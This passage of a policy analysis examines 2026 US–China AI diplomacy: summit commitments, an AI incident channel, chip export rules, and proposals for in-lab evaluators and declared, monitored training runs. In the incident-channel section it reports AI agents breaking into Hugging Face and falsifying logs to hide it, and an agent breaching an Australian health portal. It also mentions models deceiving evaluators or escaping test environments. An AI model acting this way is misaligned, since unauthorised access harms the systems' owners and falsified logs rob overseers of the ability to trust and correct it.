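The United States and China can't keep chips from outsiders by themselves. They would need the Netherlands for lithography machines, Taiwan for manufacturing and South Korea for memory, as well as Malaysia and Singapore, which host large numbers of rented chips. The most practical course is probably for Washington and Beijing to negotiate the limit and include these suppliers and hosts in talks on enforcing it. The suppliers and hosts would have to be cooperating before the limit took effect, but India or the Gulf states could join later because their absence would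 leave a smaller gap.

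## The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two countries set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not agreed to cap compute or capabilities. The talks did not include the other countries whose help they would need to enforce a limit.

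### From Beijing to Washington

After the Beijing summit, Trump said that he and Xi discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When reporters asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two governments agreed to resume talks on AI, as MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported.

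Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, led the American side of the talks and gave them a narrow aim. Semafor reported that he wanted to agree on practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar interest in the 1960s, when they tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. But such an agreement would restrict China more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. It would also slow third countries, which could otherwise build on the Chinese models.

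US and Chinese officials planned to meet in mid-September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Chen (2026), *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, these would be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Bessent used them mainly to work on the incident channel.

According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), issued late on 25 September, the two countries established a Super Intelligence Dialogue at the summit "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and agreed to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both phrases, in which "SI" means AI in general.

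CBS News reported that China confirmed both results and added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. According to an earlier Chinese account of the talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

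### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next meeting to compare how they test new models before releasing them, and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went a little further than the September text. Two governments that shared their testing methods would have a better chance of agreeing on a capability threshold later, though Bessent did not mention one. He also warned that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

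Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

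The next day, American officials described more agreement than this. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said, more narrowly, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

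The Chinese account in Global Times mentions human control of AI but not military decisions. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. In Shenzhen, the two leaders and Russia's Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war.

| Commitment | Where it appears |
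|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments' written accounts, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts, September |
| A memorandum on preventing military crises, still to be signed | China's written account, September |
| An exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's prepared speech, 10 November, as an expectation |
| AI to remain under human control | China's written account, 19 November, as Xi's appeal |
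| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's word, 20 November |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's word, 20 November |

The written commitments are mostly promises to communicate. Only the promise about military decisions would clearly restrict what a country does with AI, and it rests on Bessent's word. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider who saw a missile strike could not tell whether an officer had chosen the target or had approved a machine's choice in two seconds. The promise would not slow the development of AI, because either country could train a model of any size and still put a person in charge of using it.

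### Why Washington will not slow down

After the September summit, Trump refused to slow AI development and said he would rather not "integrate" with China, explaining, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That reasoning rules out even an exchange of information about unreleased models, as well as a cap.

Bessent has been keener on talks, but he too wants to hold them from a position of strength. In May he said he didn't think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were ahead. The United States would write its own best practices and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he said the biggest American risk on AI was China getting ahead, Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. There isn't much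 left to negotiate if the United States will talk only while it leads and will reveal little during that time.

After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is partly right. A defender with a better model can find the weaknesses in a bank's software before an attacker with a worse one does, and the Treasury has been working with the 11 largest American banks to fix theirs. But Bessent also said that every AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. That is too broad, because agents built with OpenAI's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. A lead over China does not protect against an American company losing control of its own model.

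Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" was still a change, since he had argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ noted that he made it after technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and after voters of both parties had opposed unlimited data centres. Domestic pressure may therefore do more to change his position than anything China offers. The change was small, though, because he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. That fits what Trump and Bessent have said.

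### What China says about the risks

China asks for cooperation on safety but has not offered to slow down either. On 14 September a reporter asked its Foreign Ministry about American calls to slow frontier AI and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman dismissed them, saying threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads this as an objection to how Americans frame the issue, not as a position on any particular way of slowing down.

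Chinese technical bodies are more specific about the dangers. A national standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2026. The framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. On 1 September China's internet regulator also called for vigilance about frontier models escaping restricted test environments.

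This is weak evidence against Kokotajlo's view that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control seriously, because the framework is only guidance, and a technical committee can worry about something the leadership does not. China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect such a company's training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a right to monitor a model's training. The rules may not clearly cover a company that only releases a model's weights, and they probably would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research.

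The two governments also disagree about who needs the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Bessent says the talks are possible only because America is ahead. If each government believes the other came to the talks out of weakness, each has a reason to wait for better terms.

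### Amodei's proposals

Amodei and other American executives argued in September that companies might have to pace frontier development if models became too capable for existing safeguards. Amodei proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each leading lab, with an employee's access to models during training. If a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities, the developer would reach a checkpoint. The proposal is a domestic version of a capability threshold, and it partly avoids the problem of late warnings because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for a finished model.

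He would combine this with measures to keep China behind, because a larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down. The United States would block chip sales to China, restrict distillation without the developer's permission, and stop the theft of model weights.

This plan is sensible for a pause of a few months, since it does not need China's consent, but it is a poor way to open negotiations on a longer one. Zhao expects the Chinese government to weigh the competitive consequences of any safety proposal that also protects the American lead. That is to be expected when the country asking for restraint is also cutting off China's chips. But the inspections can be separated from the chip controls. If American labs got used to having outside evaluators present during training, the United States could later offer China the same arrangement without asking its own companies to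 accept anything new.

### Chips as a bargaining matter

Access to chips is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China for a limit on AI. So far the two governments have kept the subjects apart. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, points out that the Board of Trade they created in May appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out advanced chips and AI.

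Trump signalled in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, which is one generation behind its best chips. Reportedly, none had arrived when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* after the Beijing summit. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply. Trump now says he wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, though he concedes that "China makes chips too".

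Permission to buy H200s may not help China much. Rented chips matter more because they supply much of the computing power Chinese companies use. On 16 November the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on rented chips, including those in data centres outside China. Bessent argued that banning the sale of chips makes no sense if Chinese companies can rent them abroad. The new rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

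China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China has some leverage. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and the wider trade truce runs only until 10 January.

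Renting chips to China would suit an AI agreement better than selling them. Rented chips stay outside China, where inspectors could watch how companies use them and the United States could cut off access if China broke its promises. An offer to relax the November rule could therefore be valuable to China at fairly low risk to the United States. But the administration doesn't seem to have tightened the rule to trade it away. Trump also said on 20 November that he would penalise American companies for building data centres abroad, because China would "take all of them". Such a policy would rule out Plan A's American data centres in Mongolia. Two days later, in CBS News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), Bessent said that he had not yet spoken to the president about it.

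### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

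Much would depend on the choice of threshold. Triolo thinks a likely one is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Triolo's threshold would require the United States to tell China about this, while Chan's might not unless the damage was serious. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's threshold would not cover that breach because the portal was in neither the United States nor China, so Australia would have to rely on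 the company or its own investigators to find out about it.

Governments would have reasons not to report incidents. If one reported that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, its rival would also learn how capable the model was. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful in a crisis, but whether it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Accidents seem the better place to start, since a government that reports one is not admitting to a hostile act. If it had reported several honestly, its rival might also be more willing to believe that a later cyberattack was a mistake.

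The channel could prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, which is reason enough to build it. It would do little to prepare for a cap on compute, because neither government would learn from it how many chips the other had or what the other was training on them.

### Reciprocal warning

Daley, writing in *War on the Rocks* in August, describes an arrangement that would do more to prepare for a cap. Each country could still train whatever it liked, but would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. The arrangement would forbid only runs that nobody had declared and monitored. MIRI's staged plan includes similar notices, but Daley considers them as a standalone agreement.

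National laws would require AI labs, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records they could not secretly alter. A technical body run by both countries would compare reports based on these records with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

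If the threshold had been 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI would have passed it about ten days into training GPT-6 Astra, which used almost ten times that much compute over 90 to 120 days. Continuous monitoring of the chips' use could have alerted China with 80 to 110 days of training left, even if OpenAI had declared nothing. Detecting the run only after it finished would have been far less useful, because OpenAI could have copied the model by then. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

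Daley thinks exchanging warnings could work only if both countries expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. Each must also stand to lose more from being surprised than it would gain from secrecy. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the country behind would welcome warnings, but the country ahead would have no reason to give them. The United States would also give more warnings than it received, because Chinese companies have perhaps a sixteenth of the computing power and would pass a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP much less often. A lower threshold would reduce the imbalance but require more monitoring.

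Trump's refusal to open up is therefore an obstacle to such an arrangement, although his refusal to slow down is not. An American official could answer that warnings also protect the leading country, since a follower with a new method might otherwise surprise it. That argument becomes stronger if the American lead shrinks.

Even limited monitoring could set off a cycle that Daley considers the central problem. A series of reports about compute can reveal how often a lab runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A government that fears this will restrict what it reports, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. During the test ban debates, American opponents stressed that the Soviets might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The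 method was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the most alarming ones.

Daley proposes letting the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept, and testing the equipment jointly before governments commit to positions. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods for verifying a nuclear test ban before governments agreed on one. That work took two decades, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could start as separate national or unofficial exercises.

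A warning arrangement would be a good trial for a cap because it needs much the same monitoring and would do less harm if it failed. If a meter missed a run under a cap, the cheating country might gain a decisive lead over a rival that had stopped. Under a warning arrangement, the rival would still be developing its own models. But a successful trial would not prove that a cap could work, because a country has much more reason to hide a run that a treaty forbids than one it only has to declare.

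### Near the limit or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to cooperate. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

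Others doubt that both sides want results. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a Taiwanese institute for Chinese studies, argues that the summits achieved Xi's goal, which was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University expects no substantive change from summits because the United States has already chosen strategic competition.

More hopeful specialists set a low standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought before Shenzhen that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each saw the risks and what each could do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents.

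McGuire's forecast has held up so far, because Shenzhen produced no published agreement on AI that went beyond September's. But it is about the relationship as it was in 2026, and a serious accident or a change in the American lead could make it obsolete. The case for a first step depends less on what the leaders announce than on whether officials settle who reports what to whom, and neither government has published those details.

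Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A new Congress takes office in January, and Democrats have signalled they will press for stricter controls on advanced chips. If they succeed, Trump will find it harder to offer China access to chips in return for limits on AI.
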